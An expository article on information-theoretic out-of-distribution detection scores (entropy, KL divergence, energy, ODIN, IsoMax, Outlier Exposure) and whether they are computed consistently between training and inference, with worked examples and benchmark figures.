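# Information-theoretic scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and their consistency between training and inference

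## Out-of-distribution inputs, anomaly scores and what consistency means

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a trained machine-learning model receives inputs unlike its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its classes. A neural network that sorts pictures of clothing into ten categories returns one of the ten for any picture, so it labels a handwritten 7 as a sandal or a coat, possibly with high probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) established that a very common family of networks gives high-confidence predictions for inputs far from the training data. A detector is a separate check that runs beside the classifier. It computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold.

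Many scores come from information theory, the mathematics of coding and uncertainty. They measure how many bits are needed to encode an input, how uncertain a prediction is, or how much two probability distributions differ. Developers also train most models by minimising a quantity of this kind, so it seems natural to require that a detector use the same quantity to flag inputs, and compute it in the same way. It is not obvious how much this consistency helps in practice.

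The clothing classifier can serve as a running example. It is trained on Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale images of garments. A new garment image from the same source is an in-distribution (ID) input. A digit from MNIST, an older collection of handwritten numerals in the same format, is an OOD input. None of the classifier's ten labels would be right for the digit, so it is an example of what *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls a semantic shift. A blurred shirt, whose label stays the same, is an example of a covariate shift.

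Researchers also call OOD inputs "near" or "far" according to how much they resemble the training data. Visual resemblance is a poor guide to how hard an input is to detect, even though near inputs should be hard and far ones easy. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), list garments as far from digits, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) uses the reverse task, detecting digits with a model trained on garments, because the pair is notably difficult.

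### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes a score S(x) for the input x and flags x if S(x) exceeds the threshold τ. Here, higher scores mean "more anomalous"; many authors use the opposite sign, which makes no substantive difference. Setting τ requires no outliers. Researchers usually score some ID inputs and choose the threshold so that 95% of them pass, as *Catalyst* (2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) both do.

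FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Suppose twenty in-distribution garments score 1 through 20, and five OOD digits score 10.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. A threshold that accepts scores up to 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty garments, exactly 95%. It also accepts the digits at 10.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

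The name can be confusing, because a "false positive" depends on which group counts as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found both conventions in papers that cite one another without saying which they follow. Under the other convention, the false positive rate is the share of garments a detector must reject to catch 95% of the digits. With only five digits, it must catch all five, so the threshold has to drop below 10.5. The detector then also rejects ten of the twenty garments, so the same scores now give a rate of 50%.

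AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no fixed threshold. The curve plots the share of digits caught against the share of garments wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 garment–digit pairs. The lowest digit scores higher than ten garments, the next two score higher than eighteen and nineteen, and the top two score higher than all twenty. That makes 87 correctly ordered pairs and an AUROC of 0.87. Chance gives 0.5, and a lower value means the score tends to rank digits as more ordinary than garments. AUROC can also change when FPR95 does not. If the lowest digit had scored 2.5, AUROC would have fallen to 0.79, but FPR95 would have stayed at 40% because that digit was already missed.

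AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks inputs, so doubling every score changes neither. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores have equal AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that their FPR95 is then equal too.

### Surprisal, entropy, divergence and mutual information

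The surprisal of an outcome is −log₂ p, where p is the outcome's probability under some model. It is measured in bits and equals the length of the codeword that an ideal code built for that model would give the outcome. If a model assigns "shirt" a probability of 0.9 and "coat" 0.1, the surprisal is 0.15 bits for a shirt and 3.32 bits for a coat. Surprisal is already an anomaly score for whole images, since one can fit a probability model p(x) to the clothing pictures and score a new image by its code length, −log p(x).

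Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the 0.9/0.1 split, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. The entropy of a classifier's output can be computed for any input because it doesn't require the true label. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits, scored both digits and Fashion-MNIST garments by the entropy of the prediction, and obtained an AUROC of 0.97. Even on this easy-looking task, some garments had very low entropy and some malformed digits had high entropy.

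The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

KL divergence is the average extra code length needed to code data from p with a code built for q. On stock that is half shirts and half coats, the code built for 0.9/0.1 uses an average of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.74 bits. The right code would use 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.74 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not strictly a distance. *Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

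Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = D( p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y) )

Suppose half the pictures show shirts and half show coats. Let Y be the garment, and let X record whether the picture shows a zip, as 90% of coat pictures and 10% of shirt pictures do. Without knowing X, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Knowing X reduces it to 0.47 bits on average, so the mutual information between X and Y is 0.53 bits. If zips were equally common on both garments, the mutual information would be zero.

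Entropy, divergence and mutual information are averages over a distribution, but a detector must score a single input. Some methods average over a distribution that exists for each input, such as the ten class probabilities. Others use the term that an input contributes to the average over all inputs, and these terms can behave differently from their average. In the zip example, a coat with a zip contributes log₂(0.45/0.25) = 0.85 bits and a coat without one contributes log₂(0.05/0.25) = −2.32 bits, although the average can never be negative. Training that raises the average also does not directly constrain the term for an input that never occurred in training.

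### The best score when the outliers are known

If someone knew the distribution of the foreign inputs, the choice of score would be closed. Write p_in(x) for the probability density of ID inputs and p_out(x) for that of OOD inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result of 1933, identifies the best score as the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

A threshold on the ratio r catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio therefore also optimises AUROC and the false-positive rate that benchmarks report. Any monotone transformation of the ratio is equally good, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) states for the related problem of deciding when a classifier should withhold its answer.

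The best detector depends on p_out, as a toy example shows. Suppose there are three kinds of pictures. Kind A makes up 90% of garments, and kinds B and C make up 5% each. Among digits the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, so the ratios of digit share to garment share are 0.11, 4 and 14. A detector that may wrongly flag 5% of garments should flag kind C, which catches 70% of the digits, whereas flagging kind B would catch only 20%. If the digits are replaced with handwritten letters for which the shares of B and C are swapped, the best detector flags kind B instead, even though the garments are unchanged.

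In deployment, p_out is unknown. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that it would have to cover every class outside the training set, and uses proxy outliers instead of real ones. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for every detector there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing.

One response is to score by p_in alone, which amounts to an assumption about p_out. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space, the likelihood ratio is proportional to 1/p_in(x), and ranking by low density achieves the best possible AUROC. But uniformity depends on the coordinates. Suppose each picture is described by its brightness b, between 0 and 1, and the density is 1.0 at b = 0.5 and 0.4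 at b = 0.1, so the darker picture looks more anomalous. Using b² instead divides the density by 2b, so the two values become 1.0 and 2.0, and the brighter picture looks more anomalous. The likelihood ratio stays the same because the change divides both p_in and p_out by 2b.

Järve and colleagues therefore estimated density on a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. Results still varied with the datasets used. A model of CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.869 AUROC when tested against CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, but swapping the datasets gave 0.731.

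Bitterwolf and colleagues interpret the uniform assumption more bluntly. Used as a score, a perfectly estimated density is equivalent to the output of a discriminator between ID inputs and uniform noise, and learning to distinguish clothing from noise teaches little about digits. The figures for the clothing–digit pair in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) support this view. Plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.089, which means that digits received higher likelihoods than garments in about nine out of ten pairs. A tuned likelihood ratio reaches 0.994 by dividing out a second density model that captures the images' background statistics. The 0.994 should be treated with some caution because it comes from the ratio's inventors, and the researchers behind the 2020 paper could not reproduce the inventors' results with the published code.

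No score is best against every outlier, but a score can still be "principled" if its designers state the assumption about outliers under which it ranks inputs as the likelihood ratio would, and if the trained model actually estimates the quantity in the formula. Benchmarks can test the assumption only on a sample of outliers. The estimate is easier to inspect, because its quality depends on how training and inference relate.

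### Three questions to ask of every method

1. Is the scored quantity part of the training loss?
2. Does the detector compute it in the same way during training and at inference?
3. Does the detector have access to outliers, or to other test inputs, before it flags anything?

A fully consistent detector scores what its loss optimised, by the same computation, with the same access to data in both phases.

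Training constrains a network only through its loss. The clothing classifier minimises the surprisal of the correct label, known as the cross-entropy loss. At inference nobody knows the correct label, so a confidence-based detector has to use a related quantity, such as the largest softmax probability or the energy. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which garment the picture shows, which is a different question from whether the picture is OOD. A handwritten 1 might be classified as trousers with near certainty because it shares the narrow upright shape that separates trousers from shirts. Paplhám and colleagues add that the part of a classifier's uncertainty due to lack of data vanishes as the training set grows, while the likelihood ratio does not, because adding a million shirts would not make the digit any more like clothing. They ranked fourteen methods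 by how well each finds a classifier's avoidable errors and by how well each detects OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 for near OOD inputs and 0.04 for far ones.

One practical reason to accept a mismatch between training and inference is that post-hoc scores, which researchers apply to a finished model, need no retraining. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) attribute the scores' popularity to this convenience. However, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025), such scores cannot correct errors made in training.

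Including the score in the loss does not guarantee good detection either. A density model trained to minimise −log p(x) and then scored by −log p(x) uses the same quantity in training and inference, yet this score ranked digits as less anomalous than garments. A loss computed only on garments has no term that raises the code length of digits.

Scores can be computed differently in training and inference even when the formula is the same. For example, dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and developers normally disable it at inference. Such a difference can cause harm in two ways. The first is that the threshold may no longer suit the scores. If inference adds 3 to every score in the earlier example while τ stays at 19, the garments that used to score 17, 18 and 19 now fail along with the one that scored 20, and acceptance drops from 95% to 80%. AUROC stays at 0.87,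 and resetting τ on the new scores fixes the problem.

Resetting τ does not help if the difference changes how inputs are ranked. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, ties aside, the resulting change in AUROC equals the share of ID–OOD pairs moved into the correct order minus the share moved out of it. They also tested a procedure that moves an input's internal features in the direction that raises its own class-affinity score, so that the adjustment and the score agree. It improved AUROC on validation data but lowered it on the target benchmarks, because AUROC depends on how far OOD scores move relative to ID scores.

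A mismatch between training and inference improves detection if it corrects the ordering of more ID-OOD pairs than it spoils, and several well-known mismatches do. *Catalyst* rescales scores only at inference and reduces the overlap between ID and OOD inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector that widens the gap between ID and OOD scores by softening the classifier's probabilities at inference and slightly perturbing the input.

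Developers can estimate the missing half of the likelihood ratio by training on auxiliary outliers, OOD examples that stand in for unknown future inputs, but the resulting ratio is an estimate for those outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a simple discriminator between in-distribution data and outliers is then optimal, provided the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. Valdenegro-Toro expects such a discriminator to do very well on the outliers it trained on and to fail on different ones, and recommends the approach only where the outliers are well known in advance. Detectors can also depend on outliers in less visible ways. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* notes that a competitive distance-based detector relies on settings tuned with the OOD dataset itself, or in some cases with a third dataset, which makes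 its results hard to compare with those of a detector tuned without such data.

A detector can also fit itself to the test inputs as they arrive. This can help because a batch that contains digits carries information about the distribution that was missing during training. However, the detector's decision about one image then depends on the others in its batch. A digit that arrives alone gives the detector almost nothing to fit, and the detector may accept a digit in a batch of clothing images but flag the same digit in a batch of other digits.

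## Confidence scores and the change of softmax temperature at inference

A classifier computes one number per class for each input, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_N into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Confidence-based detectors compute their scores from the probabilities or the logits. The table gives the four main scores for two pictures, for which a three-class classifier returns the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10). Each score is signed so that higher means more anomalous.

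| Score | Formula | (2, 1, 0) | (12, 11, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 1 − max p_i | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ p_i log₂ p_i | 1.20 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Largest logit | −max f_i | −2 | −12 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(f_i) | −2.41 | −12.41 |

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so both pictures get 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their energies differ by exactly 10, and a detector that uses energy treats the second picture as much more ordinary. The two probability scores can also give different results, because predictions with the same largest probability can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

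In practice, the differences between these scores are modest. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared three of them on five trained classifiers, two for the CIFAR-100 photographs and three for the much larger ImageNet collection. The average AUROC was 0.792 for the largest probability, 0.806 for the energy and 0.810 for the largest logit. On both ImageNet transformers, however, the energy had a slightly lower AUROC than the largest probability. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note that the largest logit and the largest probability often perform alike on CIFAR-10, while the logit can do much better when there are many classes. They attribute such changes to the geometry of the features each network has learned.

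### What cross-entropy training leaves open

For an input whose true class is k, the cross-entropy loss is

−ln p_k = −f_k − E(x)

where E(x) is the energy. Adding 10 to every logit raises f_k by 10 and lowers E(x) by 10, so the loss stays the same. Cross-entropy therefore does not fix the energy or the largest logit even on the training garments. It does push the largest probability towards 1 and the entropy towards 0 on those garments, but a digit's score is only a by-product of weights that the network learned for garments. Energy fine-tuning adds a term for outliers, at the price of needing some during training.

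A classifier's prediction for a foreign input is often confident. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Macêdo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the last layer of an ordinary classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input's internal features plus a constant. Each class has a flat boundary in feature space, and the logit keeps growing with distance from that boundary, however far the input lies from any training example. Suppose the constants are zero and a garment's features produce the logits (2, 1, 0). A foreign input whose features point in the same direction but are ten times as long produces (20, 10, 0). Its largest probability is 0.99995, its entropy is almost zero and its energy is −20, so all four scores rank it as more ordinary than the garment.

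Yang and colleagues describe this as a blind spot shared by all detectors that use only the logits. The logits discard the component of the features orthogonal to the class weights, so these detectors cannot use it to recognise an out-of-distribution input.

### ODIN: a higher temperature at test time

Since training leaves these scores open on OOD inputs, there is no strong reason to compute them exactly as training did. The usual change is to the softmax temperature, a positive number T that divides every logit:

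p_i(T) = exp(f_i/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T)

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing the predicted class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that takes a classifier trained at T = 1, raises the temperature at test time, usually to 1,000, and slightly perturbs the input. The score is still the largest softmax probability.

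With two classes, temperature cannot affect detection, because the largest probability always increases with the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how inputs are ranked. Suppose a classifier for shirts, coats and sandals gives a shirt the logits (10, 9, 0) and a digit, which is out of distribution, the logits (10, 7, 7). At T = 1 the largest probabilities are 0.731 for the shirt and 0.909 for the digit, so the digit is wrongly ranked as more likely to be in distribution. At T = 1,000 they are 0.33455 for the shirt and 0.33400 for the digit, which is the correct order.

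An approximation for large T explains the reversal. Let G₁ be the sum of the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others, and G₂ the sum of the squared gaps. Then

max p(T) ≈ 1 / (N − G₁/T + G₂/(2T²))

A large G₁ raises the largest probability and a large G₂ lowers it. The shirt has G₁ = 11 and G₂ = 101, while the digit has 6 and 18. At a high temperature the G₂ term becomes negligible, so the shirt scores higher because its G₁ is larger. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where ID images tended to have larger total gaps (G₁) and, among images with similar total gaps, larger squared gaps (G₂). They suggest that the cause is the resemblance between some classes. A dog photograph gets a high logit for "cat" and low ones for "car" and "truck", whereas the lower logits of an OOD image are close together.

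*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, also proves that the detection error approaches a constant as the temperature T grows. In its experiments, the error hardly changed above T = 100. Other researchers have used that temperature for a softmax baseline on Fashion-MNIST. In the limit of large T, ODIN without the perturbation ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. Cross-entropy training does not directly optimise this difference. The softmax probabilities also all lie near 1/N, where N is the number of classes, so they are no longer useful as probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) contrasts ODIN with calibration, which uses a much milder temperature to make probabilities match how often the classifier is right.

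The perturbation changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the input's largest softmax probability. To a first approximation, the logarithm of that probability rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient with respect to the pixels. ID images tend to have larger gradients, so this logarithm rises more for them.

For a DenseNet (a common type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of object photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and shrunken TinyImageNet pictures as outliers, FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%. ODIN barely helped with near outliers, which resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%.

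In two of Liang and colleagues' tests, ODIN's best temperature was 1, the training value, so the entire improvement came from the perturbation. When they trained the DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as outliers, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on uniform noise, it fell from 88.3% to 0.5%.

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and chose the T and ε that minimised FPR95 on them. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticises this reliance on OOD data and chooses the perturbation without it. Liang and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 DenseNet with settings tuned on a different outlier set, and usually got the same result. In a less favourable case, FPR95 on shrunken TinyImageNet rose from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below the baseline's 40.7%. But none of the tuning sets in this check was a near-OOD dataset.

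### IsoMax: a scale factor that disappears after training

ODIN leaves the classifier as it is. The isotropy maximization loss (IsoMax) of Macêdo and colleagues builds the change of temperature into training. Its last layer learns one point in feature space per class, called a prototype, and uses the distance from the input's features to each prototype in place of the weighted sum. With d_j for the ordinary Euclidean distance to prototype j, the loss for true class k is

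L = −ln [ exp(−E_s d_k) / Σ_j exp(−E_s d_j) ]

The constant E_s, which they call the entropic scale, equals 10 throughout training. At inference they remove it, so that

p_i = exp(−d_i) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

and the detector scores an input by the entropy of these probabilities. In terms of temperature, the network trains at 0.1 and runs at 1. Macêdo (2022), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, a doctoral thesis on IsoMax and its successors, presents the principle of maximum entropy as their theoretical foundation.

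The scale lets the network reach a low loss while its inference probabilities stay close to even. For example, a garment might be at distances 1.0, 1.6 and 1.7 from three prototypes. With the scale, the nearest class gets a probability of 0.997 and the entropy is 0.04 bits. Without it, the probability is 0.489 and the entropy is 1.51 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58.

Removing the scale can also correct an ordering, by the same mechanism as in ODIN. If the shirt's distances to the prototypes are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 and the digit's are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.3, the scaled probabilities are the same as in the earlier example at T = 1. The shirt then has an entropy of 0.84 bits and the digit 0.53, which is the wrong order. Without the scale, the entropies are 1.48 and 1.57 bits, which is the right order. When the probabilities are this close to even, the gap between the entropy and its maximum is roughly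 proportional to the variance of the distances, so the score mostly measures how unequal the distances are.

IsoMax's scale affects every weight in the network during training, whereas ODIN's temperature, chosen after training, affects only the output. Macêdo and colleagues tested this difference with networks trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Networks trained with a scale of 10 that was removed at inference detected outliers better than networks trained with a scale of 1 and given a temperature of 0.1 or 10 at inference. Detection improved as the training scale rose from 1 to 3 to 10, then levelled off. Keeping the scale at inference made the entropies as low as an ordinary classifier's and eliminated the further gain, so the method depends partly on the mismatch between training and inference.

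Their main comparison used DenseNets and ResNets, another common type of network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with five runs each. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC for some of the DenseNet results. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training data and outliers | Ordinary loss, largest probability | Ordinary loss, entropy | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.9%, 0.865 | 66.9%, 0.868 | 22.9%, 0.967 |
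| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 35.2%, 0.951 | 30.4%, 0.958 | 5.4%, 0.989 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 79.5%, 0.801 | 75.2%, 0.818 | 76.4%, 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 80.7%, 0.771 | 76.2%, 0.787 | 51.0%, 0.928 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 18.5%, 0.965 | 16.3%, 0.969 | 5.9%, 0.985 |

Switching an ordinary classifier's score to entropy helps a little, and changing the loss as well usually helps much more. The exception is CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where IsoMax improves AUROC but does not lower FPR95 compared with the ordinary classifier's entropy score. Classification accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-100 it was 77.5% with either loss. The method also worked on text, where a network trained to sort newsgroup posts separated them from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.900, against 0.854 for the largest-probability baseline.

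How IsoMax compares with ODIN depends on the data used to tune ODIN. Macêdo and colleagues report that IsoMax outperforms ODIN when ODIN is tuned on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the network. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the average AUROC over three outlier sets is then 0.920 for IsoMax and 0.864 for ODIN. In another experiment, they tuned ODIN on OOD images and used the entropy score. An ordinary classifier with ODIN then reached an AUROC of 0.925, slightly above plain IsoMax at 0.919, and its FPR95 was much lower, at 35.6% against 54.9%. However, IsoMax needs no outliers and no extra computation. On a GPU, ODIN's perturbation took about 39 milliseconds per image, while a complete IsoMax prediction took about 12.

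### What the maximum-entropy argument justifies

Under the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes formulated in 1957, one should choose the highest-entropy probability distribution consistent with what is known, because any other would add an assumption that the data do not support. Macêdo and colleagues apply this to classifiers, arguing that a network should be as unconfident as it can be while still predicting the right classes, whereas cross-entropy drives its confidence towards certainty. They prefer the unscaled probabilities because removing the scale raises the entropy without changing any predicted class. They add that IsoMax does not maximise entropy directly and may not reach the maximum.

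This is a reasonable but incomplete argument about the shape of ID predictions. Any positive scale preserves the predicted class, and a smaller scale always gives higher entropy. If correct predictions are the only constraint, the principle therefore implies shrinking the scale towards zero, where every input gets the same uniform distribution and the entropy score can no longer separate ID from OOD inputs. The principle alone can't determine which scale to use, so Macêdo and colleagues use experiments to choose one that works across their datasets.

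The argument is weaker as a justification for the detector. Detection requires a difference in entropy between garments and digits, and high entropy on garments does not create one. Macêdo and colleagues give a separate reason to expect this difference. Training pulls ID inputs towards their own prototype and away from the others, so ID entropy should be comparatively low. The score then works if OOD inputs lie at more equal distances from the prototypes, as they observed in their data. But this is an assumption about p_out that neither Jaynes's principle nor the loss guarantees. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind of truck could easily lie close to a "pickup truck" prototype and far from the rest.

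Their experiments with label smoothing support separating the two claims, because discouraging confidence is evidently not enough to produce a good entropy score. Label smoothing also discourages overconfidence, by training a network on targets that give the other classes a little probability. Adding it to IsoMax lowered the average AUROC of the CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 0.973 to 0.808, even though the researchers had tuned its strength on OOD data. With the ordinary loss, label smoothing raised AUROC from 0.919 to 0.949 on the DenseNet but lowered it from 0.912 to 0.789 on the ResNet.

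Macêdo and Ludermir, who developed IsoMax, soon stopped relying on entropy alone. Their *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021) rescaled all features and prototypes to unit length and scored inputs by the distance to the nearest prototype. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, this reduced FPR95 from 36.3% with the entropy score to 19.4%. On the original IsoMax network, the same distance score was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. One likely reason is that the original loss depends only on differences between distances. Adding the same amount to every distance leaves the loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so training had not required inputs to be near any prototype.

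The enhanced loss still gave no benefit on near outliers. Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022), in *Distinction Maximization Loss*, tested it on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and found an FPR95 of 82.8%, against 82.4% for an ordinary classifier. With TinyImageNet as the outliers, the figures were 28.4% and 81.9%. Their replacement score adds the entropy to two terms based on the distances. They also reset the temperature after training because the probabilities of IsoMax-type networks are too low to serve as estimates of accuracy. They use the combined score only for far outliers and the largest softmax probability for near ones, where it gave better results. Choosing between the two scores therefore requires some knowledge of which outliers to expect.

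## Outlier Exposure and the score its training loss implies

Cross-entropy training on garments leaves a digit's confidence score as a by-product. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, shows the classifier auxiliary outliers during training and penalises confident predictions on them. For a classifier with K classes that gives class y the probability q(y|x), the loss is

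L = E_in[−ln q(y|x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_j ln q(j|x)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over labelled ID inputs. The second averages over the outliers and is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u, which gives every class 1/K, and the prediction. The constant λ sets its weight. The outlier term is a KL divergence up to a constant:

−(1/K) Σ_j ln q(j|x) = ln K + D(u‖q)

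Because ln K is constant, the cross-entropy term falls only when the network's prediction moves closer to uniform. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the KL divergence as the typical form of the loss. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is 2.30 nats for a uniform prediction (a nat is 1.44 bits). For a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others, it is 4.15 nats, so the divergence is 4.15 − 2.30 = 1.85 nats.

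At inference, the detector scores inputs by their largest softmax probability, the same score used with an ordinary classifier. The loss pushes that probability towards 1/K on outliers, so training and inference are nearly consistent, but training requires outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten passes over the data with λ = 0.5. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web pictures. Average AUROC over the test outliers rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. Near outliers were again the exception, and the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.754 to 0.757.

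The training outliers need not closely resemble the test outliers. Exposing a house-number classifier to natural photographs raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 0.964 to 0.998. But variety matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Cutting the web collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

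### The score of the optimal predictor

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a network would predict if it minimised this loss exactly. Suppose training mixes λ outliers with every ID input. Let p(in|x) be the probability that an input x from this mixture is ID, and p(y|x,in) the probability of class y if it is. The expected loss at x is then proportional to

−Σ_y t(y) ln q(y|x), where t(y) = p(in|x) p(y|x,in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K

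This is the cross-entropy between t and q, which equals the entropy of t plus D(t‖q). Only the divergence depends on the network, and it is zero exactly when q = t. The largest probability of the optimal predictor is therefore

max q(y|x) = p(in|x) [max p(y|x,in) − 1/K] + 1/K

When test outliers follow the same distribution as the training outliers, the best score is the likelihood ratio r(x), and p(in|x) = 1/(1 + λr(x)) gives the same ranking. Outlier Exposure's confidence score also depends on how clearly the input belongs to one class.

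This can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose the ten-class clothing classifier receives a garment halfway between a shirt and a coat, with p(in|x) = 0.9 and a top class probability of 0.5, and a handwritten 1 that resembles trousers, with p(in|x) = 0.5 and a top class probability of 1.0. The garment scores 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46 and the digit scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.55. The detector therefore ranks the digit as more likely to be ID, although p(in|x) is much higher for the garment.

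Whether the reversal occurs depends on λ, which is 1 in the example. With λ = 2, p(in|x) falls to 0.82 for the garment and 0.33 for the digit, and their confidence scores become 0.43 and 0.40, which is the right order. The ranking by p(in|x) is the same for every λ.

The reversal also depends on using only the largest probability as the score. The optimal predictor gives every class at least (1 − p(in|x))/K, so the smallest probabilities carry information about p(in|x) that can be missing from the largest one. If the garment can only be a shirt or a coat, the other eight classes get 0.01 each, while for the digit the nine classes other than trousers get 0.05 each. The outlier term of the loss uses the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction, which is 3.84 nats for the garment and 2.76 for the digit. Using this cross-entropy as the score restores the right order,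 because the digit's prediction is closer to uniform.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the two scores on the same fine-tuned networks, which isolates the effect of scoring with the trained quantity. Replacing the largest probability with the cross-entropy raised average AUROC in all four cases:

| Training data | Largest probability | Cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
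| CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.922 | 0.955 |
| Places365 (scene photographs) | 0.906 | 0.925 |

They found the largest gains on datasets with many classes. For the TinyImageNet network tested on Gaussian noise, AUROC rose from 0.765 to 0.971.

Neither score helps if an ID input's class is impossible to guess. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the best prediction for a photograph of that side is 1/K for each class. If the training outliers are poker chips, the loss trains the classifier to make the same prediction for them. No score computed from these probabilities can then separate the coins from the chips, even though the two are easy to tell apart.

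### Losses whose optimal score is p(in|x)

Alternatively, the network can have a background class, an extra output that it learns to predict for outliers. The optimal predictor gives this class probability 1 − p(in|x), which ranks inputs as the likelihood ratio does and easily separates coins from chips. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, treats this kind of detector as a rough upper bound on achievable performance when the OOD distribution is known in advance.

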